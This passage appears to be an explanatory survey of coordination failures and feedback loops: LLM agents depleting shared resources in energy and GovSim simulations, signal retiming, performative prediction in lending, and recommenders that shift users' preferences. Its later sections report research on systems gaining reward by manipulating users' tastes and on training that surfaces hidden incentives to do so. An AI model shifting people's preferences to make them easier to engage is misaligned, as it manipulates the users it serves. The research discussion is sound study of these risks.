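If sellers were trapped, a rule that applied to all of them could help, since no seller would lose customers by following it. El and Zou encountered such a rule when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed training for sales and social media.

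### Four agents and one reserve

Unlike the competitors in El and Zou's experiment, the agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) depend on each other's success because they all draw on the same supply of energy.

Each run had four agents, all copies of one language model, and each agent managed an electricity user with its own generator and battery. Every agent had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) during the day and needed 10 kWh at night, although it could switch off up to 3 kWh of that demand. An agent that stored its whole surplus was usually 2.75 kWh short at night and could request the difference from a shared reserve. If the reserve ran out, the agents had to buy expensive power from the grid.

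The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started with 30. Each day it gained

r · S · (1 − S/60)

where S is the energy in the reserve and r is its rate of renewal. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full, and there is none when it is empty. Heavy use also gradually reduced the reserve's capacity.

In each of 24 rounds, every agent chose how much energy to store, contribute, request and switch off. It knew the state of the reserve and how much the reserve was about to gain, but not the other agents' choices or when the run would end. The agents could not communicate with each other. Each was told in its prompt to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted, and was warned that heavy withdrawals would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, including itself.

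The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, running each model ten times in each condition. In the main experiment, they changed only the renewal rate. The next table shows how far the reserve fell below half its current capacity at the end of each night, averaged over the run. Nights when it was above that level count as zero.

| Largest possible daily gain | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
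|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

Together, the four agents were 11 kWh short each night. All three models preserved the reserve when it could replace that much and drew it down when it couldn't, so the prompt did not make them wasteful in general.

In the scarcest condition, the reserve was effectively empty at the end of at least one night in 29 of the 30 runs. This first happened in round 14.3 on average for Grok, 17.0 for Gemini and 19.8 for GPT. At least 93 per cent of the grid power that each model's groups had to buy came in the second half of the run. All three models also drained the reserve when the researchers made it renew faster and raised demand in proportion.

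With a daily gain of 9.17 kWh, the agents could have prevented this by saving only about 2 kWh a night between them, or 0.5 kWh each. Once the reserve was empty, they were 11 kWh short every night, and it could not recover unless they contributed their own energy.

Grok seems to have requested whatever it needed each night. Each battery started with 2.5 kWh, which covered most of the first night's shortfall. If every agent had stored its whole surplus and requested the rest of its demand, the group's requests over the first twelve rounds would have averaged 1.11 times the reserve's largest daily gain. The reserve would then have run out in round 14, not counting the slow loss of capacity. Grok's requests also averaged 1.11 times that gain, and its groups emptied the reserve at almost exactly that point.

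### Whether draining the reserve was an equilibrium

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the result a coordination failure, meaning an avoidable harm that follows from independent choices. The stricter definition also requires that no agent could have done better by changing only its own choice.

The researchers computed two benchmarks to compare with the models' behaviour. In the first, a planner chose one policy for all four agents to maximise the group's total supply over time. The planner preserved the reserve, so the models could have done so too. In the second, each simulated agent maximised only its own supply, and they searched for an approximate equilibrium.

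The second result depended on how much the agents valued the future. When each round counted for 95 per cent as much as the one before, a benefit ten rounds away was worth about 60 per cent of an immediate one, and the selfish agents preserved the reserve. At 90 per cent, it was worth only 35 per cent, and they drained the reserve, with an average shortfall of 58.2 per cent in the scarcest condition, close to Grok's 57.6.

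Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion, since patient selfish agents could have avoided it. The language models behaved as if they were impatient, but the researchers don't infer that they discounted the future, because poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve renewed itself could have produced the same pattern. Grok's behaviour closely matched simply requesting each night's needs, which suggests that it may hardly have considered the future.

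The benchmarks also do not show whether draining the reserve was an equilibrium. A game can have both a good equilibrium and a bad one, as with the ten players who could settle on either a cheap link or an expensive one. One agent could have kept the reserve stable by cutting its own use by about 2 kWh a night, but the other three would have received most of the benefit. Whether this would have been worthwhile for the agent depends on how long it expected the run to last and how much it valued later rounds.

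Researchers could distinguish a planning mistake from a coordination failure by holding three agents to their recorded behaviour and searching for a better policy for the fourth. If the fourth agent could improve its own long-term supply by requesting less, it was making a mistake that better planning could correct. If it couldn't, the group was in a coordination failure in the strict sense, and each agent would need some assurance that the others would save too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a search of this kind, but only for the simulated agents in their benchmark.

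They tried only one remedy, making the models reason for longer. This reduced Gemini's average shortfall in the scarcest condition from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent. GPT's rose from 39.4 to 46.3 per cent and Grok's from 57.6 to 58.1, though either increase could be due to chance. They did not test communication, shared rules or different prompts.

### Earlier simulations, and what helped

Researchers had tried several of these remedies in GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and can then discuss them. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

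If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 remain and the lake refills completely, so each can catch 120 tons over a year. If each catches 20 in the first month, none remain. Even 12 tons each is too much, because the stock falls from 100 to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and the agents can't all catch 12 in the third.

Piatti and colleagues tested this scenario and two equivalent ones, about grazing and pollution. Eight of the 13 models in their main results never lasted the full twelve months. GPT-4o did best, lasting the year in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 and GPT-4-turbo with 40. When a greedy newcomer joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the figure fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

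Among the four models that had lasted the year in more than a tenth of runs, agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent compared with those that could. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits that the resource could sustain.

A prompt based on the question "What if everybody does that?" also helped groups last longer, by four months on average. Each agent was told that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as a benefit of moral reasoning, but the prompt also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many may have been unable to work out. In a separate test without a group, no model chose a sustainable harvest more than 30 per cent of the time.

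*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), a smaller reproduction, confirmed the main pattern in the fishing scenario. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted twelve months in all three runs, while smaller models collapsed within about two months. The "everybody" prompt extended GPT-4o-mini's survival from one month to twelve. The GPT-4o agents lasted the year but underused the lake, each catching only 71 of a possible 120 tons.

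Some groups mixed models of different abilities. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted the year in every run. Groups of three DeepSeek-V3 and two GPT-4o-mini agents lasted the year in one run out of three, and groups of two DeepSeek-V3 and three GPT-4o-mini agents collapsed after the first month. The more able DeepSeek-V3 agents could persuade the GPT-4o-mini agents to catch less, but only after the first harvest, which was sometimes too late.

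The wording of the task mattered as well. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where the agents had to remove rubbish, but kept the mathematics the same. Eight of the models that had failed at fishing also took this test, and five of them lasted all twelve months. A group's failure in one scenario is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would manage a different shared resource.

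These results suggest remedies to try with the energy reserve, such as letting the agents talk or telling each one to request no more than a quarter of the expected gain. The results don't show whether models have become better or worse at sharing, because the energy agents had no way to communicate and at least two of the three models were small versions.

In GovSim, models that better predicted the effects of their actions kept the resource going for longer. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later cited public-goods and coordination experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), even groups of smaller models with altruistic instructions sometimes starved because they harvested too little from a plentiful resource.

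GovSim's agents all have the same role and the same right to harvest, whereas *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the discussions and the "everybody" prompt from GovSim, so its agents can see the stock and everyone's past harvests but can't negotiate. The energy agents could not see what the others had taken. Running the energy experiment with and without that information would show whether the information is enough to make the agents hold back.

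## Traffic signals and lending models that change what they respond to

Many systems are corrected at regular intervals. For example, a traffic engineer retimes signals using the latest traffic counts, and a lender retrains its credit model on recent loans. Each correction may suit the data it was based on, but drivers and applicants respond by changing their behaviour, which changes the next data. Repeated corrections can settle on a poor outcome or never settle.

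### An engineer who keeps retiming a signal

*Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) describes two roads that meet at a traffic signal just before their shared destination. Each takes 1 minute to drive without traffic. While its light is green, the narrow road can discharge 30 vehicles a minute and the wide road 60. Thirty-five vehicles set out each minute, and the signal divides each minute of green time between the two roads.

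A road's capacity is its discharge rate multiplied by its share of the green time, and its saturation is its traffic divided by its capacity. Engineers have traditionally tried to make the roads leading to a signal equally saturated. At first the narrow road has 48 seconds of green and the wide road 12, which gives them capacities of 24 and 12 vehicles a minute. Drivers have switched between the roads until both take 2.11 minutes, which leaves the narrow road 98.2 per cent saturated and the wide road 95.3 per cent.

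To even this out, the engineer moves 0.3 seconds of green to the narrow road. If nobody switched roads, the textbook's delay formula would give about 1.84 minutes on the narrow road and 2.93 on the wide one. Drivers move to the narrow road until the times are equal again, at 2.26 minutes. The narrow road is still more saturated than the wide one, so the engineer gives it more green time, and the process repeats.

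| Retimings | Green, narrow road (seconds) | Green, wide road (seconds) | Total capacity (vehicles a minute) | Travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 12 | 36.0 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 11.7 | 35.85 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 10.9 | 35.45 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 10.5 | 35.25 | 5.11 |
| 20 | 49.88 | 10.12 | 35.06 | 16.58 |
| 50 | 49.998 | 10.002 | 35.001 | 856 |

Moving one second of green from the wide road to the narrow one raises the narrow road's capacity by half a vehicle a minute but lowers the wide road's by a whole one. Demand stays at 35 vehicles a minute, so as more green is moved, the spare capacity shrinks from 1 vehicle a minute to almost nothing and delay rises steeply. In the limit, the narrow road has 50 seconds of green and the wide road has 10, capacity equals demand, and the delay is infinite.

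The engineer keeps adjusting the green times because the saturations never become equal. The wide road has a longer red light and less traffic, and in the formula both lengthen the wait at any given level of saturation. Travel times therefore match only when the wide road is less saturated than the narrow one, and the engineer infers that the wide road has more green time than it needs.

If drivers had kept to their roads, the green times would have changed only once, because they depend on the traffic on each road. The average trip would have taken about 2.20 minutes, slightly longer than at the start, so equal saturation was not quite the right aim even with fixed traffic. But the runaway delay comes from drivers switching roads in response to the new green times.

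Giving the wide road all the green time would raise capacity to 60 vehicles a minute and, by the same formula, cut the trip to about 1.01 minutes. The engineer could have reached this result with the same rule by starting from a different split of green time. With 15 seconds of green for the narrow road and 45 for the wide one, the wide road would take 1.10 minutes with all the traffic on it, and the narrow road would take 1.25 minutes even when empty. Everyone would choose the wide road, and the rule would then give it all the green time.

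*A splitting rate* (Smith and Mounce, 2011) gives another simple network in which equal saturation makes traffic unstable and unpredictable, even though drivers change routes in reasonable ways.

This is the milder form of target drift. The aim is still to keep trips short, and the setting that works best once drivers have responded to it stays the same. But the green times that suit the current traffic change each time the engineer resets the signals to match them.

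The delay of 856 minutes is not a forecast, because the example holds demand at 35 vehicles a minute, whereas real drivers would cancel the trip or travel at another time long before they faced a 14-hour wait. The example also lets drivers settle completely between retimings. *Traffic Equilibrium with Responsive Traffic Control* describes this kind of alternation as a highly idealised model of what happens from day to day.

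### Local signal rules with a network-wide guarantee

Boyles and his co-authors adapted the example from the work of the mathematician M. J. Smith. In *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example* (1979), Smith showed that Webster's method, a standard way of timing signals, could severely reduce a network's capacity once drivers chose their own routes. He made the same point about responsive signals, which adjust to the traffic, in *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks* (2009).

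Smith also proposed a better rule, now called P0. It multiplies the delay at each approach by that approach's discharge rate, and moves green time towards the larger product. At the start of the example, drivers on both roads lose 1.11 minutes, so the products are about 33 for the narrow road and 67 for the wide one. P0 moves green time to the wide road, where each second of green lets through twice as many vehicles. As long as drivers use both roads, the delays are equal and the wide road's product is twice the narrow road's, so green time keeps moving to the wide road until nobody uses the narrow one.

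*Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability* (Smith, Liu and Mounce, 2015) models drivers changing routes and signals changing green times from day to day. It shows that although P0 needs only local measurements, under natural conditions it always keeps traffic and green times within what the network can handle, provided demand is steady and the network can carry it.

Liu and Smith (2015) show that, with simple delay formulas, the two kinds of adjustment bring the network close to an equilibrium in a finite number of steps. Their model leaves out queues long enough to block the junction behind them. The guarantee also concerns capacity, so travel time may not be the lowest possible.

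Another local rule, max-pressure control, came from radio networks, where it decides which links should transmit. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the controller at a junction compares the queue for each movement with the queues on the road ahead, and gives green to the set of movements with the greatest pressure.

Suppose 20 cars are waiting to go north, where 15 others are already queueing, and 12 are waiting to go east, where 2 others are queueing. If both streams can leave at the same rate, the eastbound cars go first because the difference between their queue and the one ahead is 10, compared with 5 for the northbound cars. Sending the northbound cars first would mostly move them from one queue to another.

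Max-pressure control needs no demand forecast, and it keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any signal plan could. *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012) proves a version of this for demand strictly within the network's capacity, if traffic conditions in different periods are independent draws from the same distribution.

Al Asif and his co-authors list several simplifications that the usual proof relies on. Under these simplifications, queues take up no space, vehicles reach the next queue instantly, and each turning movement has its own queue. A fixed share of vehicles also makes each turn, whatever the signals do. This last simplification rules out the behaviour that caused the engineer's trouble, because drivers who switch to a quicker route change those shares.

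*Traffic control which maximises network throughput* tests both rules outside these conditions. In a simple network where drivers choose their routes, P0 achieves the highest throughput at every level of demand, but max-pressure control does not. In two other small networks, both rules let less traffic through as demand rises beyond capacity. The paper proposes a modification that fixes this, but Smith (2022) notes that such results for excess demand covered only certain simple networks.

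### A lender whose scores change its applicants

Earlier signal timings had helped to produce the traffic counts the engineer used. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such feedback loops. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

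Applicants may also respond to the scoring rule itself. In a simulation that Perdomo and his co-authors based on real credit data, applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, but their true chance of default stays the same. The lender's model creates a proxy gap between score and risk, whereas the high interest rate changed the risk itself.

Suppose a lender uses a model with settings θ. Let R(θ, φ) be the average loss that settings φ would have on the data that arise while θ is in use. A *performatively stable point* is a model that is the best response to the conditions its own use creates:

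R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ, φ) for every φ

A lender who retrains a stable model on the latest data gets the same model back. A *performatively optimal point* has the lowest loss once people have responded to it:

R(θ, θ) ≤ R(φ, φ) for every φ

The stability condition evaluates the alternative φ on the data that θ produced, while the optimality condition evaluates it on the data that φ itself would produce. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares a stable point to a Nash equilibrium, and an optimal point to the choice of a player who moves first and anticipates the response.

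### Retraining towards a stable point

Suppose θ is the size of loan that a lender offers to people with good credit scores, and z is the average return on each unit lent. The lender's payoff is

zθ − θ²/2

where θ²/2 is the cost of making larger loans. The prospect of a larger loan encourages applicants to manage their money better, so z = 1 + θ/4.

The lender doesn't know this, so it measures z, treats it as fixed and chooses the best loan size for that value, θ = z. If it starts by lending nothing, it estimates a return of 1 and sets θ to 1. The return then rises to 1.25, so it sets θ to 1.25, and so on.

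| Loan size θ | Return z after applicants respond | Payoff | Next θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 1.31 | 0.859 | 1.31 |
| 1.31 | 1.33 | 0.882 | 1.33 |
| 4/3 (stable) | 4/3 | 0.889 | 4/3 |
| 2 (optimal) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

With the applicants' response included, the payoff is θ − θ²/4. Retraining settles at θ = 4/3, where the payoff is 0.889, although it could reach 1 at θ = 2. The lender misses this higher payoff because it ignores how its own loans affect the return, much as drivers ignore the delay they cause to others.

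A lender that started at the optimum would also move away from it. With z at 1.5, the lender would calculate that reducing θ from 2 to 1.5 would raise its payoff from 1 to 1.125. But applicants would respond to the smaller loans, z would drop to 1.375, and the payoff would fall to 0.94.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and his co-authors prove that retraining converges if the response to the model is weak enough. Three numbers matter. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss must rise on either side of its minimum. If

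ρ = εβ/γ < 1

there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. In the lending example, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 1/4, so each round leaves a quarter of the previous distance.

Without these conditions, retraining may go on for ever. One of their examples fits a school that predicts a pupil's chance of dropping out. The school helps if the prediction is at least 1/2, and its help always works. If it predicts 0, it does nothing and the pupil drops out, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. The school then helps, the pupil stays, and retraining changes the prediction back to 0. No single prediction is stable. The school's response changes abruptly at the threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can reverse the outcome.

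Such thresholds are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin, where pupils' chances of graduating jumped at the cutoff for receiving help.

### When a stable point is a good one

A stable point lies near the optimum if the data respond only weakly to the model. Perdomo and his co-authors show that the distance between them is at most

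2Lε/γ

where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change by one unit. If the lender can choose any θ from 0 to 2, L is 2 and the bound is 1. The actual distance is 2/3.

The gap grows quickly as the response gets stronger. Suppose z = 1 + aθ, so that a was 1/4 in the original example.

| Strength of response a | Stable θ | Payoff | Optimal θ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.617 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
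| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.889 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 10 | 5 |

Retraining converges in all three cases, so convergence by itself says little about whether the lender has found a good policy.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that a stable point can even be the worst point available. Their example has the same form as the lender's payoff, without the fixed part of the return. Let z = 0.8θ, with θ between 0 and 10. Retraining still converges because ρ is 0.8. A lender that starts at θ = 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, and eventually stops lending.

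The true payoff is now 0.3θ², so it falls from 0.3 to 0.19, 0.12 and 0.08, and continues towards zero. Each choice is the best response to the latest data but leaves the lender worse off. Smaller loans give applicants less reason to improve, so small loans then appear to be the best choice. At θ = 10 the payoff would be 30. The bound on the distance is 16, which is too loose to be useful because the whole range is only 10 wide.

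The threshold in this example, γ/(2β), is half the threshold for convergence, γ/β. Miller and his co-authors show that if ε is at most γ/(2β) and the data respond to the model in a sufficiently regular way, the true loss is convex, so a search that steadily lowers it will not get stuck in a poor local minimum. Between the two thresholds, retraining can converge reliably to the worst possible choice.

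### Why finding a stable point can be hard

Retraining can fail to reach a stable point even when one is easy to find. Suppose larger loans attract fraud, so that z = 1 − 1.5θ, and θ must lie between 0 and 1. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1, but anyone who knows the formula can solve θ = 1 − 1.5θ to find the stable point at 0.4.

Anagnostides and his co-authors show that no such shortcut is likely to work in general. They prove that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, so a fast method for either task would give a fast method for the other.

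This holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model, as in the lending examples. The difficulty comes from having many settings. A lender might offer 50 kinds of loan, where the return on each depends on the amounts of all the others, and each amount has a lower and an upper limit. If the lender knew which amounts were at which limit, it could find the rest by solving linear equations. But each amount can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives 3⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 7 × 10²³, and no known method reliably avoids a very long search in the worst cases.

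Fast methods still exist if ρ exceeds 1 by a very small amount relative to the precision required. For larger ρ, any method that learns only by submitting a model and seeing the retrained version may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of settings. This result does not depend on unproved assumptions about PPAD.

These are worst-case results, so they do not show that an ordinary lender faces a hard problem. The paper shows that finding a local optimum can be hard in the standard model of applicants who alter their features to get a better score, but it leaves open whether finding a stable point in that model is hard. In this model, a lender labels each type of applicant as good or bad, and a local optimum (a component-wise maximum) is a set of labels that the lender cannot improve by changing any one of them.

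### How a mixture of models can be stable

Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the lender use several models and choose among them at random. A *stable mixture* satisfies

average of R(θ, θ) ≤ average of R(θ, φ) for every φ

where both averages are over the models θ in the mixture. No single model would have done better on all the data that the mixture produced.

They prove that a large family of ordinary learning methods produces such mixtures. A learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the loss of the best single model in hindsight. A method has *no regret* if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the data. Suppose a lender uses such a method for many rounds and then picks at random from all the models it has used. The mixture's expected distance from stability is at most the average regret. The proof is short because regret and distance from stability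 are defined by almost the same comparison, between the models in use and the best fixed alternative on the data those models produced.

The school shows the difference from ordinary retraining. Instead of using only the latest outcome, it can predict the average of all outcomes so far. If it starts at 0, its predictions are

0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, …

and they approach 1/2. About half the pupils drop out, so no fixed prediction would have done much better on the same records.

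A prediction of exactly 1/2 is still unstable on its own. The school would help every pupil, nobody would drop out, and a prediction of 0 would have fitted the data perfectly. If the school instead chooses between 0.49 and 0.51 at random, half the pupils drop out and the average squared error is 0.2601. The best fixed prediction on those records is 0.5, with an error of 0.25, so retraining would appear to gain only about 0.01. Moving the two predictions closer to 1/2 makes the apparent gain as small as the school likes.

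The hardness result and the result about no-regret learning are therefore compatible. Anagnostides and his co-authors require a single model that is the best response to its own data. A mixture has a weaker requirement, since it only has to match every fixed alternative on the pooled data. Averaging its models doesn't generally produce a stable model. For example, 0.49 and 0.51 average to 1/2, which is an unstable prediction.

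In a later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo show that if ρ is at most 1 and the mixture meets a slightly stricter condition, the average of its models is itself stable. The hardness result begins at almost exactly this limit.

The same paper gives a method that reduces the number of models a lender has to try. With the general no-regret method, reducing the error tenfold can take a hundred times as many deployments. With the new method, each tenfold reduction takes roughly the same number of extra deployments, and that number grows in proportion to the number of settings in the model. This would help a lender whose scorecard has 20 settings, but probably not one using a neural network with millions.

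The theorem about mixtures holds only if the loss is convex and people respond to the model that the lender draws. With some non-convex losses, every mixture is far from stable. If applicants prepare for the whole mixture before they know which model will score them, their behaviour depends on all the models at once, and the theorem no longer applies directly. A lender using a mixture would also have to explain why similar applicants received different decisions by chance.

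A stable mixture can still perform badly. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier examples in which stable solutions have the highest possible loss. No-regret learning can stop a lender from endlessly adjusting to changes that its own model causes in the data, much as re-fitting the local rewards of an AI pipeline keeps them accurate for the current pipeline. But the lender still doesn't learn what would happen under a very different policy.

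### Aiming for the optimum directly

To find that out, a lender has to learn how people respond. Miller and his co-authors propose doing this in two stages. The lender first tries different models and estimates how the data change, then chooses the model with the best predicted result after the response. In the original lending example, the first two rounds provide enough information. The return was 1 at θ = 0 and 1.25 at θ = 1, and a straight line through those points gives an optimum of θ = 2. But this works only if the response is linear, including beyond the loan sizes the lender has tried.

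The optimum may also be bad for the people whose behaviour the model predicts. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, study a forecaster whose predictions partly fulfil themselves. Suppose a treatment would normally work for 60 per cent of patients, but a placebo effect makes the success rate

0.4 × (forecast) + 0.6 × 60 per cent

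A forecast of 60 per cent matches the success rate exactly and has an average squared error of 0.240. A forecast of 80 per cent raises the success rate to 68 per cent. That forecast is 12 points too high, but its error is 0.232, the lowest possible, because outcomes are easier to predict when more of them are the same. Ordinary retraining would have kept the forecast at 60 per cent.

In this case, more patients recover. But if the treatment normally worked for 40 per cent of patients, the optimal forecast would be 20 per cent. That forecast would make the predictions more accurate while lowering the success rate to 32 per cent.

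## Recommendation systems that change what their users want

A lender's offers can change how its applicants behave, but the lender's target is still to get its money back. A recommendation system chooses the videos, posts or products that each user sees. If its global target is to give users what they want, it can change that target by changing what they want. This is the stronger form of target drift, and the drug that leaves people wanting nothing else was an extreme case of it.

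The usual local proxy is engagement, such as clicks or watch time. A system can raise engagement by finding what users already like or by shifting their tastes towards content that is easier to provide.

Suppose a system makes one recommendation a day for ten days. Its user values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, where each value is the chance that the user clicks on that kind of recommendation. After three days of seeing only B, the user values A at 0.4 and B at 0.9.

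| Shown for ten days | Expected clicks | Worth by the first preferences | Worth by the later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 7.8 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

B gets 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.8 clicks. Over four days the two choices would get the same number, and over any longer period B gets more. A was the right choice by the user's first preferences, and B was right by the later ones. "Serve the user's preferences" could now mean either set, and better data on clicks would not settle which one to use.

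A system that optimised only for the next click would keep showing A. But if the user had already spent three days on B, the same system would keep showing B. Both choices are performatively stable, because retraining on the resulting clicks would not change them.

### How a training method can reveal an incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system whose designers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become more predictable. They call an incentive to change the users *hidden* if the system does not act on it, for example because its training counts only the next click.

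They built a small test of whether such an incentive stays hidden. A learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and is trained only on the reward for the current round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, so a short-sighted learner should always defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 a round and constant cooperation would earn 0. Cooperating counts as failing the test because the learner gives up reward now for a better position in the next round, much as a recommender might give up clicks on A to build users' taste for B.

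Ordinary learners almost always passed, but many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimised only its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the procedure copied them. Selection had a similar effect on the simulated laboratories that never cheated.

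Q-learning, a standard method, failed in three of five runs without any such selection. In most of the rounds it learned from, it repeated its last move, and in those rounds cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns −0.5.

Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news service. Showing an article raised users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top articles came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience usually shrank to a single type of user. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that changing the training method can strengthen it. They tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment so that the learners did not benefit from their own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the small tests but not in the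 news service.

Real platforms have something like this outer layer of selection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that platforms run trials to find the ranking algorithms that best retain users. An algorithm that optimises only for the next click could therefore be kept because of its effects on users over months.

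### Preference shifts in simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards content they expected to see. Some tastes made users more predictable and so easier to engage. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another long-term engagement. A third also planned for the long term, but its score included how much users would have valued its choices if they had kept their initial preferences, and if they had developed their preferences from random recommendations.

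| Preferences used to judge the choices | Immediate | Long-term | Long-term, adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term system earned the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The adjusted score prevented this. Carroll and his co-authors call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it was 30 per cent compared with the ordinary long-term system.

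The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-term system would benefit from shifting users' tastes, which may not be true of every real platform. They could also read the simulated users' preferences directly, which a real platform can't do, so they trained a model to infer preferences from past choices. The model's scores were inaccurate, but it still ranked the adjusted system well above the ordinary one. A platform might use such a model to check a new recommender before releasing it.

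### Which preferences should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences an AI system should serve if it can influence them. Let R(xₜ, θ) be how much a person in state of mind θ values what happens at step t, where θ includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person starts in state θ₀ and ends in θₙ, and the system's actions can affect the path between them. The designers have to choose which θ to use to evaluate each step.

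| Preferences that count | Total to maximise | Choice over ten days in the example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Σ R(xₜ, θ₀) | A | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Current at each step | Σ R(xₜ, θₜ) | B | Rewards shifting people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Σ R(xₜ, θₙ) | B | Ignores objections people had before they changed |
| Considered | Σ R(xₜ, θ*) | Depends on θ* | Someone has to decide which preferences are the right ones |

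Recommenders that plan for long-term engagement come closest to using current preferences, since each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. In one of the paper's examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at 100, so the total is positive from the third one onwards. If only his final preferences counted, the total would be positive from the first.

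Using initial preferences would protect Bob, but a therapy chatbot that did so might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that a patient endorsed at the start. Using initial preferences can also lead a system to influence people in ways they come to regret. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate a poet's life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

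Considered preferences are those a person would have after suitable reflection, perhaps with better information and fewer biases. They would be an attractive standard if designers could identify them, but people disagree about what counts as suitable reflection, and a designer who is sure of the answer may be imposing their own view.

Shortening the period over which a system plans is only a partial remedy. It removes the reward for slowly changing users' tastes, but it also leaves delayed harms out of the system's planning, such as the trust a site loses by showing clickbait. Another option is to judge a system by the preferences people would have developed without it, but a tutor or therapist is supposed to improve on those preferences.

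Carroll and his co-authors also propose a stricter rule, under which a system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. Suppose that without the system the user in the first example would see A and B equally often. Ten days of this would be worth 5.5 by the user's first preferences and 6.5 by their later ones. Showing more of A would lower the 6.5, and showing more of B would lower the 5.5, so the rule would forbid any change.

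They compare eight standards in all and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They are still hopeful that AI systems can strike acceptable compromises, because people manage to help one another without having settled the question.

### Experiments on real feeds

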